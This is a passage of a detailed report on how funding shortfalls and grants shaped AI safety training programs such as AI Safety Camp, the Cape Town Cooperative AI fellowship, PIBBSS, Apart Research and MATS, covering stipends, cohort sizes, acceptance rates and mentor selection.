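| Sought from donors | Organizers' salaries, in the same appeal as edition 10 | $28,000 minimum, up to $313,000 | $15,000 minimum, up to $300,000 |
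| Known income | $99,000 left from the SFF | $103,000 in donations and SFF money, plus later funds | $45,115 on Manifund and $90,000 from the SFF, plus matched gifts |
| Projects | 26 | 32 | 27 public |
| Participants | 130 to 159 | No published total | No published total |
| Organizers | Two volunteers, with back pay found later | Three, paid | Two, paid |
| Stipends | From the $99,000 | Leads and low-income countries | Planned for low-income countries |

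### Who can take an unpaid place

An unpaid place at the camp is easier to accept than one at MATS, since nobody has to move or resign. But someone who already works evenings to pay the rent may not have ten hours a week to spare. The work comes to about 130 hours over three months, so a $1,000 stipend is worth less than $8 an hour. It could replace a badly paid side job, as Ellen wanted, but not a salary. Chris Leong, who led a project, wrote that his stipend had made him less anxious about money and let him concentrate on the research.

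Living in a low-income country is also only a rough measure of need. One former participant pointed out that a Cambridge student may struggle to buy groceries while a student in a poorer country gets help from their parents. But judging 123 requests individually would have taken time, and the organizers were short of time as well as money.

The number of applicants did not fall when stipends became uncertain. The camp had 229 team applications for 2022, 219 for 2023, 222 for 2024 (edition 9) and 405 for edition 10. Ellen called this a 65% rise, which implies about 245 for edition 9, so the count of 222 may have missed some late applications. Interest in AI safety was growing at the time, and the totals do not measure how many people stayed away because they needed to be paid.

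Edition 9 had about 130 team members from 222 to 245 applicants, an acceptance rate of 53% to 59%, compared with 15% at MATS that winter. If teams in edition 10 were the same size, the camp had about 160 places for its 405 applicants, and the rate fell to around 40%. Higher demand would explain the drop, since the number of projects rose.

The funding shortage seems to have made the camp less selective about its project leads, whereas MATS became stricter. An additional online project needs no housing or office space, so it requires little beyond the organizers' attention. For edition 9, when they were unpaid, the organizers said they had settled for a quick evaluation. They rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. For edition 11, AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch had given detailed feedback on 31 research proposals and accepted 19, a rejection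 rate of 39%. A different person was judging different proposals, so pay may not fully explain the change, but the organizers had predicted a change in this direction.

There is no published dropout rate. Ellen called stipends a "commitment device", which implies that unpaid people are more likely to leave, but the camp has not compared paid and unpaid people. Three of the 29 projects advertised for edition 9 were not running in January, possibly because they failed to find a team.

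Evidence on returning leads is also thin, and comes mostly from supporters' comments on the edition 11 appeal. Leong took part in 2020 and later led a project. Karl von Wendt was a participant in 2022 and a lead in 2023, and Orpheus Lummis was a participant in 2024 and a lead in 2025. Nell Watson wrote that the camp had supported her projects over several cohorts. The comments show that some participants become leads, which helps a program that can't recruit well-known mentors. They don't include a retention rate, and people who had a bad experience are unlikely to comment on a request for donations.

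### Losing organizers

The camp's operations coordinator left in 2023 because of the salary freeze. Linsefors's reason for stepping back after edition 10 is less clear. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 despite wondering whether this was "a vicious cycle where the organizers leave for lack of funding", after which funders hold back for lack of organizers.

Linsefors replied that she was tired of organizing and wanted to do other things. She wrote that this was normal for her after running the same event a few times, and that she still thought the camp was great. Her answer counts against the simple version of Chen's theory, as does the fact that the camp had found money for her salary by then. But during edition 9, the organizers had written that they were both a little worn out from running operations, and that a third staff member would make the program more sustainable. A lack of money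 can wear organizers out by leaving too few people to do the work, even if nobody leaves over pay.

The camp then struggled to replace her. In Ellen's price list, hiring a third organizer depended on raising $70,000, and the camp raised less than that. It was still looking for a third organizer during the matched fundraiser, and the edition 12 appeal lists the post in its second tier, after basic running costs.

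The camp depends more on Ellen when its team is smaller. Linsefors estimated that without someone committed to it long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of ending each year, and said that Ellen had always been that person. Ellen also did most of the fundraising, because Linsefors did not write grant applications.

Ellen thought unstable funding had affected quality too. He said editions 3 and 4 were the weakest and that the camp had run both on very little money. But he had been burned out during one, and the pandemic forced the other online at short notice, so the budget may not have been the main problem.

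### Why donors held back

In a comment on the January 2024 notice, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason not to fund the camp. He expected the strongest applicants to choose MATS and other more prestigious programs, and he could find only two papers from the camp's projects since 2022, neither at a top conference. He also argued that counting new researchers is the wrong measure if a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research.

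Linsefors accepted that the camp's average participant was weaker than MATS's. She said programs like MATS would be the only ones worth running if only the top people mattered and those programs never rejected any of them. She doubted the first condition and thought the second absurd, since some of the camp's participants later got into MATS. She also thought papers from the camp were a poor measure of its value, because most of the benefit came from what people learned and did afterward.

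Her argument is strongest on the second condition. MATS thought that many of the people it narrowly rejected for the winter 2023–24 cohort were talented. That makes a cheap program with a lower bar more useful, though a donor still can't tell from this how many strong researchers the camp finds.

Arb Research tried to measure this in an assessment that the organizers commissioned. Its preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. At the camp's own figure of $600 to $3,000 per participant, that would be roughly one new researcher for every 10 to 20 people. Two of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. The main investigator was not, but the directors and the organizers could comment on the report before it came out. The estimate also counts every new researcher equally, which is the weakness Kwa identified.

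Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus, thought the camp had less impact than MATS but cost about 50 times less. That ratio is probably too high. Using MATS's marginal cost of $21,000 per fellow in winter 2023–24, the ratio is between 7 and 35, or somewhat more if MATS's fixed costs are included. The camp could still be good value at the lower end of that range, depending on how much a donor thinks the average participant gains.

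Doubts about quality had also begun before the organizers worked unpaid. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the LTFF, recalled reviewing the team leads for what he thought was the 2023 edition. He was enthusiastic about only a few, considered funding just their teams, and then recommended against a grant, though he still thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp. If he had the right edition, this was before the salary freeze, so the volunteer period cannot have changed his mind. Linsefors suggested that his taste in projects might explain the change, since the camp accepts any project above a minimum standard. She also noted that he stopped supporting the camp just as funding fell across the field.

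Other objections were about Ellen. He believes that advanced AI cannot be made safe and must be stopped, and he oversees the camp's projects on pausing or stopping AI development. Chen was reluctant to fund that agenda because he found it polarizing. Kwa was more concerned about Ellen's ability to recognize good research, because Ellen had promoted technical writing that Kwa considered baseless. One potential donor who might have covered the whole gap called the aim of stopping AI reasonable but declined, mainly because of how Ellen reasoned and argued.

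Ellen regretted sharing some of the writing before it was ready, but defended its argument. He and Linsefors also said his views had little effect on most of the camp. About five projects in each of the 2024 and 2025 editions were about stopping or pausing AI, and roughly five times as many were on other topics. Each organizer could accept projects independently. Linsefors also supported the stop and pause projects, but unlike Ellen, she thought solving the technical problem was worth trying too.

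One critic speculated that Open Philanthropy could not risk being associated with Ellen. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that assessed the camp replied that the camp leaders' part in protests had not affected its decision, and that protests alone would rarely matter much for a program of this kind. He did not give the reason for the decision. Ellen guessed that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, and conceded that his public criticism of its support for AI companies hadn't helped.

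Ellen's positions also attracted money. Of the first $20,000 in the matched fundraiser, $15,000 came from two donors who wanted it spent on stop and pause projects. The SFF gave no main grant for edition 10, explaining that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money had become tighter, but it supported the camp in 2025 with Ellen still in charge. Doubts about quality and about Ellen put off some donors, but the camp's income also depended on how much the remaining donors had available to give.

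Several people suspected that donors were copying one another. Chen was puzzled that others were not more enthusiastic, and gave this as one reason not to donate more. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who gave $5,500, remembered the same pattern in the previous fundraiser, when former participants praised the camp but doubts followed because the usual funders had not contributed. He decided to ignore those funders because he thought they had underrated the camp since its first edition.

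The way the organizers asked may also have lost them support. After two winters of appeals to save the camp, one commenter warned that they could not keep announcing a possible last edition, and that donors would want a plan for steadier finances. He also suspected that the $300,000 goal put off small donors, who might not notice that $15,000 was enough to keep something going. Linsefors answered that the camp had survived every year by running the program its organizers thought best, and she wanted evidence that changing it would bring in more money.

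Her answer partly proves the commenter's point, because a donor who knows that the camp always survives has less reason to believe the next warning. The first warning was credible, though, because the organizers had already worked without pay and edition 10 went ahead only after people gave. Manifund donations did fall from $65,500 for edition 10 to $45,115 for edition 11, but they might have fallen anyway, and the SFF's grant made the camp's need less urgent. The edition 12 appeal opens with the offer to double each donation and contains no threat of closure.

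## Small programs that opened part-funded, shrank or were cancelled

AI Safety Camp could drop most of its stipends because its participants stayed at home. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship couldn't do the same, since it brought people to Cape Town for three months from January 2026 and they needed flights, housing and money to live on. AI Safety South Africa, a small nonprofit, ran the fellowship with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems.

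The program had funding for six fellows and room for nine more at about $20,500 each, according to the organizers' appeal on Manifund. It needed another $184,500 to fill every place, or $123,000 to reach 12 fellows, the bottom of the organizers' ideal range. It ended up with ten fellows.

### Cape Town: from six fellows to ten

The appeal mentions more than 1,000 applications and a deadline of 1 October 2025, so the organizers wrote or last updated it shortly before applications closed, when they could not yet have finished choosing fellows. The program was due to start on 10 January, according to a referral form from the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, so the organizers had about 14 weeks after the deadline to find the money, make offers and arrange travel.

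On 9 September, the University of Cape Town AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, and *Announcing the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) followed two days later. Both described the fellowship as fully funded. In such notices the phrase normally means that fellows don't pay their own costs, which was accurate, but applicants could not have guessed from it that half of the 12 places did not yet have funding.

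The six funded places almost certainly depended on the foundation's conditional pledge of $100,000. At $20,500 each, they cost $123,000, and the organizers' only other money was $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, enough for one fellow. The organizers expected the foundation to waive its condition, and the foundation had reasons to do so, since it had set the research direction and supplied the network of mentors.

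Funding ten fellows at the advertised cost would have taken $205,000, which is $75,000 more than the two known sums combined. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* also lists as funders the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the company Lambda, which provided computing. At least one person also donated through Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably covered much of the difference, but the foundation does not report amounts or dates, so it is unclear how late the organizers learned they could take ten.

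The organizers had found mentors before they had the money. The September announcement named Google DeepMind, Oxford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Toronto, and the appeal said that mentors were secured. The foundation's report names eight mentors, including Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. It does not mention anyone losing an offer.

The program accepted about one applicant in 100. The rate would have been roughly 0.6% with six places and about 1.5% with 15, so it would have been extremely selective at any size it considered. The people who would have taken places 11 to 15 were probably strong too. The shortage therefore reduced the number of fellows, but there is no sign that it lowered their quality. The program offered $200 to anyone who referred a successful applicant, but it did not lack applicants.

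A small cohort also left less room to balance different aims. The listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, which carries a warning that its text is AI-generated, states that at least 30% of fellows would be South African. The ten fellows came from eight countries, so if each is counted under one country, at most three were South African, which was the minimum required. With six fellows, the rule would have required two, a third of the cohort.

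### PIBBSS: a call that waited for the money

PIBBSS helped run the Cape Town program and will hold its own winter fellowship there from November 2026. Its name stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, now shortened to Principles of Intelligence. Since 2022 the organization has run a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology with mentors in AI safety.

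In its retrospective on the 2024 program, PIBBSS wrote that it would formally open the 2025 fellowship "once we have funding confirmed for the next year". Meanwhile, it asked people to fill in a form about their research interests, partly so it could approach suitable mentors and funders in time. This delay was easier on people than leaving applicants without an answer would have been, because nobody had yet done a work test or turned down another offer.

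The delay may have done little harm. PIBBSS then issued a call with a deadline of 26 January 2025. If the fellowship began in mid-June, as it had in earlier years, about 20 weeks remained between the deadline and the start, slightly more than MATS allows for winter 2027. Mentors may have waited longer, but PIBBSS did not report losing any.

Open Philanthropy's support appears later still, in three grants totaling $1,686,290 that Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* dates to May 2025. PIBBSS may have opened applications with money from other donors, or Open Philanthropy may have told PIBBSS its decision months before the published date. If neither happened, PIBBSS opened applications without the assurance it had said it would wait for.

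The fellowship had become smaller every year before that:

| Summer | Fellows | Mentors | Known Open Philanthropy grant for the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | Not known |
| 2023 | 18 | 11 | $239,000 |
| 2024 | 12, one of them part-time | At least 9 | None known |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from PIBBSS's reviews of those years and its 2023 program review. Information on the grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*. Open Philanthropy said its 2025 grants followed its March 2023 support, which suggests that it did not fund the 2024 fellowship. PIBBSS thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the LTFF and others for their support in 2024, but did not name Open Philanthropy.

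PIBBSS blamed its budget only for cutting the closing retreat and never said that the missing grant was why it had six fewer fellows. The 2024 program also moved to London, where fellows spent the full three months in residence. The 2023 fellows had worked remotely for the first half and then shared an office in Prague. The longer residence probably cost more per person, so PIBBSS could have had fewer fellows even on the same budget. It may also have chosen to run a smaller cohort, as it reported that the 2024 fellows were more senior on average and produced more work ready for publication.

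Eight of the nine mentors who answered said they were pretty or somewhat likely to want to mentor again, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their usual work. PIBBSS did not report how many came back, and some of those who didn't answer may have been less satisfied.

Funding may also have influenced the choice of topics. PIBBSS planned to look for donors willing to support particular research directions, and on 9 January, 17 days before the deadline, it added a track on cooperative AI. The Cape Town organizers let donors pay for fellows working outside the main topics. Such arrangements can pay for places that a general budget can't cover, but they also give donors a say in which applicants are suitable.

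### Apart Research: fewer staff and a narrower path

Apart Research, an online training and research organization, selects people in stages. Anyone can join a weekend hackathon. The most promising teams develop their ideas for several weeks in a program called the Studio, and some then enter a part-time fellowship lasting a few months. In a 2025 appeal, Apart Research warned that its money would run out that June. It asked for $954,800 to cover a year of costs, including pay for eight full-time staff. This was about 40% more than the $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months.

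According to its appeal, Apart could continue for six months with $477,400 or three months with $238,700. These are exactly half and a quarter of the annual budget, so Apart was planning to run at the same size for a shorter time. The closest any of these organizers came to announcing a cancellation was Apart's plan for $120,000, under which it would have cut staff and stopped all its programs, keeping only enough to maintain its position in the field and work on automated tools.

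A past donor asked in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* whether Apart had lost a major grant, why it seemed to have no reserve, and whether it had hired too quickly. Apart replied that it had been confident of getting money from the LTFF because it had done better than promised with its last grant. Apart said its application was the second-highest-rated of those its grantmaker at the fund had handled, but the LTFF was short of money and turned the application down because of its size. Late replies from funders then left little time for a public campaign.

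This account comes only from Apart, and rejected applicants often believe they came close. But it fits the LTFF's known shortage of money, and Apart also admitted its own mistakes. It had expected donations to keep growing as they had from 2022 to 2024, and in hindsight thought it might have been better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Apart's strong record had made it more confident about the renewal, but did not increase the funds the LTFF had available.

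By November 2025, Apart Research had about four full-time staff, half the number in its spring budget. It said it was working at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. It had also missed out on a second paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which it attributed to capacity issues.

Far fewer people moved on from Apart's hackathons to supervised work in the Studio after the spring appeal. The Studio had taken 40 people between December 2024 and the appeal, but the total had reached only 45 by November. Apart's count of hackathon participants rose from more than 3,500 in the spring to more than 5,000 in November.

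Apart reported 105 fellows in both appeals, which could mean that nobody new had started. But it also reported 22 peer-reviewed papers in both, despite a new NeurIPS acceptance, so it may have reused old text. At least one later hackathon project had reached the fellowship.

Apart estimated a cost of $12,500 for a hackathon with at least 300 people, or about $42 each, compared with $1,000 for a Studio participant and $5,000 for a fellow. Hackathons can therefore keep growing when there is little money for supervision. Because Apart expects most people to leave after each stage, it can also cut places in later stages without withdrawing offers, and participants who would have advanced in a better year may never know.

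Apart continued to run fellowships in 2026, including one with Atlas Computing on software security. Applications closed on 31 May, according to *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, and participants were to work part-time on mentor-led projects. Apart was already offering to run fellowships for partner organizations that wanted to explore a topic or find people to hire. This gives Apart another source of work, but the partner's interests then help determine which research is included.

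### Cancellations that leave no trace

These three organizers reported a Cape Town program smaller than intended, a delayed call and a lost retreat at PIBBSS, and a reduced staff at Apart. None reported canceling a whole cohort for lack of money.

Cancellations may still be common, because they can leave little public record. An organization that closes has nobody left to write a retrospective and no next cohort to advertise in it. If an organizer drops a program before applications open, the public record may contain at most an old call for mentors. Apart wrote that other AI safety organizations had faced serious funding gaps throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, but declined to name them. Apart had some reason to present its troubles as common, since it was defending its own appeal. Still, an organization trying to keep its staff and mentors has good reason not to publicize that it may run out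 of money.

The surviving accounts may also overstate the danger, since an appeal raises more money when the danger looks serious. Apart wrote that its momentum would stop in June without immediate funding, yet it was still running hackathons in November. That doesn't prove it exaggerated, because donations may have kept it going and its staff did shrink. The Cape Town organizers called the size of the cohort their most urgent risk, but later described the program as a great success even though it had two fellows fewer than their ideal minimum. Both statements could be true, but neither measures what the missing fellows would have added.

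### Why a small cohort is more fragile

Suppose a program has fixed costs *F* and a marginal cost per fellow of *v*. With *n* fellows, the average cost per fellow is *v* + *F*/*n*. If the cohort halves, each fellow's share of the fixed costs doubles, which matters more the larger *F* is.

In Cape Town it seems to have been fairly small. Stipends took 46% of the budget and accommodation 10%, while research managers, operational overhead, the retreat and the office together took 18%. The organizers did not say what cohort size their $20,500 assumed. If it was 12, and if those four items were completely fixed, the cost would have changed like this:

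| Fellows | Shared cost per fellow | Total cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $7,380 | $24,190 |
| 10 | $4,428 | $21,238 |
| 12 | $3,690 | $20,500 |
| 15 | $2,952 | $19,762 |

Halving the cohort from 12 to six would have raised the cost per fellow by 18%, which is noticeable but hardly a reason to abandon the program. However, this figure probably leaves out some staff time, because the budget has no separate line for the operations team and AI Safety South Africa also had a $117,000 Open Philanthropy grant for general support. If the fellowship used $60,000 of staff time paid for from other funds, for example, that would add $10,000 per fellow in a cohort of six and $4,000 in a cohort of 15.

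Reading applications also takes the same staff time however many people a program admits. If each application took 15 minutes (an illustrative figure), reading 1,000 would take 250 hours, or about 42 hours per place for a cohort of six and 17 for a cohort of 15. A part-funded program that attracts a huge number of applicants can spend much of its scarce staff time on people it rejects.

Fixed costs matter more at Apart, where staff pay made up 73% of the proposed budget. Apart told donors that adding a fellow to an existing cohort would cost much less than the $5,000 average. But that depends on keeping enough staff to supervise fellows, and Apart's staff had also shrunk to half the size in that budget. An organization that has lost its project managers has to hire one before it can add a fellow, which Apart estimated would cost about $90,000.

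Losing a mentor should also do more damage in a small program. If places were divided evenly, one departure would remove 12.5% of them in a program with eight mentors, the number named in Cape Town, but only about 4% at MATS, which had 23 mentors in winter 2023–24. The small program would have fewer fellows to reassign, however. With ten fellows and eight mentors, one departure would leave just over one fellow without a mentor on average, compared with nearly three at MATS.

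No mentor was reported to have withdrawn in any of these cases, so they don't show how easily a small program could recover from a withdrawal. The Cape Town announcement advertised Oxford, but the foundation didn't list Oxford as the affiliation of any of the eight mentors it named. A mentor may have dropped out, but the foundation's list is incomplete, and one of the named mentors could also have an Oxford affiliation.

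The more immediate danger in Cape Town was having too few fellows for the mentors. With only six fellows, at least two of the eight named mentors would have had nobody to supervise unless mentors shared fellows. A new program that recruits well-known researchers but has no fellows for them may find it harder to get them back the next year.

The organizers were more worried about the fellows' contact with one another. A group of six has 15 possible pairs, a group of ten has 45 and a group of 15 has 105. Most of those pairs will never collaborate, so the value of a cohort may grow much more slowly than the number of pairs. But a fellow working on an unusual topic in a group of six could easily find that no one else understands it.

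A shared workplace can provide some of that company. PIBBSS's 12 fellows in 2024 worked at LISA, a London office shared with other AI safety researchers, and some praised being around many people absorbed in interesting work. They still wanted a closer cohort, and PIBBSS concluded that the closing retreat had been more valuable than it had realized. In Cape Town, where the organizers were still building a local research community, the program's retreat took 3% of the budget, or about $615 per fellow.

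## MATS from 2024 to 2026: more mentors than places, and a two-year grant

The Cape Town program risked having too few fellows for its mentors. MATS had a similar imbalance on a much larger scale when it planned its winter 2024–25 program, a year after the cohort it had chosen on a short budget. The 87 prospective mentors who applied expected to take about 223 fellows in total, but MATS was planning for 80.

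The 223 is a sum of rough guesses, about 2.6 fellows per applicant, and includes people MATS would have rejected regardless of its budget. But money explains some of the gap. Before the winter program began, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told donors that MATS could take more of the interested mentors and fellows the following summer for $35,000 per fellow. At that price, adding 143 places to go from 80 to 223 would have cost about $5 million. MATS had quoted $21,000 a year earlier, so if the two figures cover the same costs, a given donation now paid for 40% fewer places.

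### From 87 applicants to 38 mentors

In winter 2023–24, MATS's leaders decided how many fellows each mentor should get. Afterwards, MATS said it would set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. It also wanted its research to be less dominated by interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. They worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most covered several fields. Six worked on interpretability, six on control (containing AI systems that may be untrustworthy) or red-teaming (attacking systems to find their weaknesses), and five on governance or security. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

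Advisors mostly rated applicants in their own fields. For each applicant, they could give a score from 1 to 10, recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state their confidence and declare any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviews, which works out at roughly 30 per advisor. Every applicant had at least three reviews except one late applicant, who had one.

MATS then averaged the scores, taking confidence and conflicts into account. It generally accepted applicants who scored 7 or higher. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it thought its group of advisors might be biased. In neglected fields, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings.

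MATS divided the slots using the advisors' scores and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from past fellows and from its research managers, so their earlier supervision at MATS could help or hurt them.

MATS chose the cutoffs of 5 and 7 partly to reach its target of 80 fellows, so the budget also influenced which mentors got in. A researcher with a score of 6, even a returning mentor, might have got a place only in a year with more funding.

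MATS accepted 38 mentors, or 44% of the 87 applicants. Its figures by research area leave out one applicant:

| Research area | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Mentor applicants working on interpretability were about half as likely to be accepted as those working on oversight and control, although as many advisors worked on interpretability as on control. This fits MATS's plan to shift its research portfolio, but the interpretability applicants may also have had lower scores. The interpretability mentors who were accepted had an average of 2.6 fellows each, the most of any area.

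Even with so many willing mentors, MATS ended with 77 fellows, three short of its target. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it gave the spare slots to others and accepted more mentors from its waiting list. It also made room for one very prominent researcher who had come forward late. MATS wrote that it had been less successful at bringing in extra mentors and fellows than it had hoped. It had money for a few places that it could not match with a mentor in time, whereas a year earlier, in winter 2023–24, most mentors had wanted more fellows than it could fund.

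### The dispute over anonymous advisors

MATS called its system a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. It published the procedure so that funders could trust the result, but did not name the advisors at first.

One reader objected that this left outsiders with very little to check. The reader could infer almost nothing about an advisor's judgment from a past job at an AI company or an interest in control. The reader wanted MATS to publish names, or at least to be much more specific about its criteria.

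MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where reviewers can be frank without fearing reprisals. The integrity of that process depends on the editors, who in this case are MATS and its main funders. The reader suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its grant recommenders. Only a minority of those recommenders had agreed to be named, but the reader thought even a few names helped. The reader added that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and, in their view, has a poor record.

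MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors, including Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn. The other two asked to stay anonymous. It also named five people it had added for summer 2025.

Nanda, Sharkey and Perez had all mentored at MATS, and MATS said it ignored any rating that advisors gave themselves, which suggests that some advisors were also applying. Those advisors would have rated people in their own field who were competing with them for the same 80 places. Conflict-of-interest rules cover friends and colleagues better than rivals. MATS may have had little alternative, since the people best placed to judge a mentor are often mentors themselves and 18 of the 30 it invited were unavailable. Without the individual scores, nobody outside MATS can tell whether this affected the selection.

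### Grants for one cohort, then for two years

For its first few years, MATS paid for its program with grants that usually covered one cohort each. Open Philanthropy made all the grants below except the one from the LTFF.

| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Not known | Not known | Second cohort, summer 2022 |
| June 2022 | SERI MATS, from the LTFF | $316,000 | Support for the program |
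| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | Not known | Third cohort, winter 2022–23 |
| 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort, summer 2023 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | General support for MATS |
| After November 2023 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Apparently summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | An extension for up to ten mentors and fellows |
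| May 2025, reportedly | MATS | $23,648,000, reportedly | Two years |

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists the grants for the second and third cohorts, and Longterm Wiki also records the October 2024 award. Open Philanthropy mentioned a separate grant to BERI for the summer 2023 cohort, but the table omits this grant because its amount is unknown.

The two-year grant is known from a second-hand report, so comparisons that use its size or date are provisional. MATS's accounts are consistent with a large award, since Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied nearly all the cash it received in 2025, but they don't confirm the amount. If the report is right, the grant was 2.7 times the total of all earlier Open Philanthropy awards whose amounts are known.

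MATS's planning horizon had begun to lengthen before that. Open Philanthropy made the $3,382,029 award as two grants to MATS Research, the program's own charity, instead of to AI Safety Support or BERI. If the grants covered the two cohorts listed, MATS could plan about a year ahead in 2024. The later award would then have doubled that horizon and multiplied the annual amount by about three and a half, from about $3.4 million to $11.8 million. The increase looks smaller if the comparison includes other grants, such as the one for the extension.

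### The cohorts compared

Figures on applicants since summer 2024 come from unsigned analyses that MATS (2026) generated from its selection data in May 2026, while redesigning its admissions. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of offers for summer 2026. A dash means no figure is public.

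| Cohort | Prospective mentors | Mentors | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | – | 15 | 461 | 60 | 13.0% | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | – | 23 | 429 | 63 | 14.7% | 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | – | – | 1,184 | – | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 878 | 77 | 8.8% | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | 1,296 | – | – | – |
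| Summer 2026 | – | 100 planned | 2,203 | 120 planned, 126 offers | 5.7% of applicants got offers | 1.2 |
| Autumn 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The missing cohort sizes, for summer 2024 and winter 2026, were probably around 90, since MATS has 95 and 93 mentor evaluations for those cohorts. That would mean acceptance rates of about 8% and 7%. The estimate is rough because the number of evaluations doesn't always match the number of fellows. Summer 2025 had 106 evaluations for 98 fellows.

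The number of applicants nearly tripled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024. Part of the increase may come from a change in how applicants were counted. By autumn 2024, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, everyone submitted a general pre-application before applying to a particular mentor, and this may have brought in people who would not have finished a longer form. Winter programs also attract fewer applicants than summer ones, so it is better to compare the same season across years. Applications rose 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025, 48% from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026, and 52% from summer 2025 to summer 2026, by which time MATS had shortened the form again.

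The acceptance rate fell because applications grew faster than places, not because the budget shrank. MATS added places in almost every cohort for which it has published a figure.

Most of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 never reached a mentor. Only 804 got as far as applying to individual streams, and at least one stream ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 people on a waiting list. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people had accepted an offer by the time of the analysis. With more funding but the same rankings, MATS could have offered places to at most 63 more people whom a mentor had approved, an increase of 50%. A larger increase would have required mentors to lower their standards or rank more people.

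Some applicants get in after an earlier rejection. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may be determined and unusually strong, so this doesn't mean that a typical rejected applicant gets in later. But a third cohort each year shortens the wait for those willing to try again.

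### Whether the fellows got weaker

Mentors' ratings show no sign that MATS's fast growth led it to admit weaker fellows. The average rating was 7.2 out of 10 in summer 2024, 7.3 in winter 2024–25, 7.2 in summer 2025 and 7.5 in winter 2026, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The share of fellows rated at least 8 in those four cohorts was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%.

Winter 2026 was the first cohort that MATS recruited after the reported date of the two-year grant, and it had the best ratings. Ratings rose from summer 2025 by somewhat more than chance would usually produce with about 100 ratings in each cohort. But MATS had also begun to review some applications centrally, and the mentors and rating forms had changed. MATS saw no clear jump in quality.

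These ratings have the same weakness as those from 2023, because mentors were judging people they had chosen. MATS also found that the scores for skill, research, safety knowledge and commitment were mostly correlated, so mentors may have been recording one general impression.

The applicant pool became more qualified, at least on paper. The share with a doctoral degree rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. The same analysis gives only 8% for summer 2026, but its percentages for that cohort add up to 75%, compared with about 100% for the others. A quarter of that cohort's applicants probably had no usable answer, and they may include many of those with doctorates.

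MATS also checked whether its coding test was useful. Across three cohorts, scores on the CodeSignal test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. This makes the shortage of tests in winter 2023–24 look less harmful, because the tests MATS couldn't afford may not have identified better researchers. But the evidence is limited because most people with low scores never became fellows, so nobody knows how they would have done. A test that successfully keeps out weak programmers can look useless when only the people admitted are compared.

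Information from applications explained only 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. Missing data on rejected applicants affects these figures too, but they still suggest that people just above MATS's cutoff are not much better than those just below, which strengthens the case for extra places.

### What changed after the grant

MATS's largest expansion was its move from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. Individual cohorts grew more slowly. Just before or around the time of the grant, the summer cohort had 21 more fellows than the previous winter's, and MATS planned to add another 22 the following summer. If winter 2026 had about 90 fellows, the winter and summer cohorts together grew from 175 fellows in 2025 to about 210 in 2026, not counting the autumn cohort.

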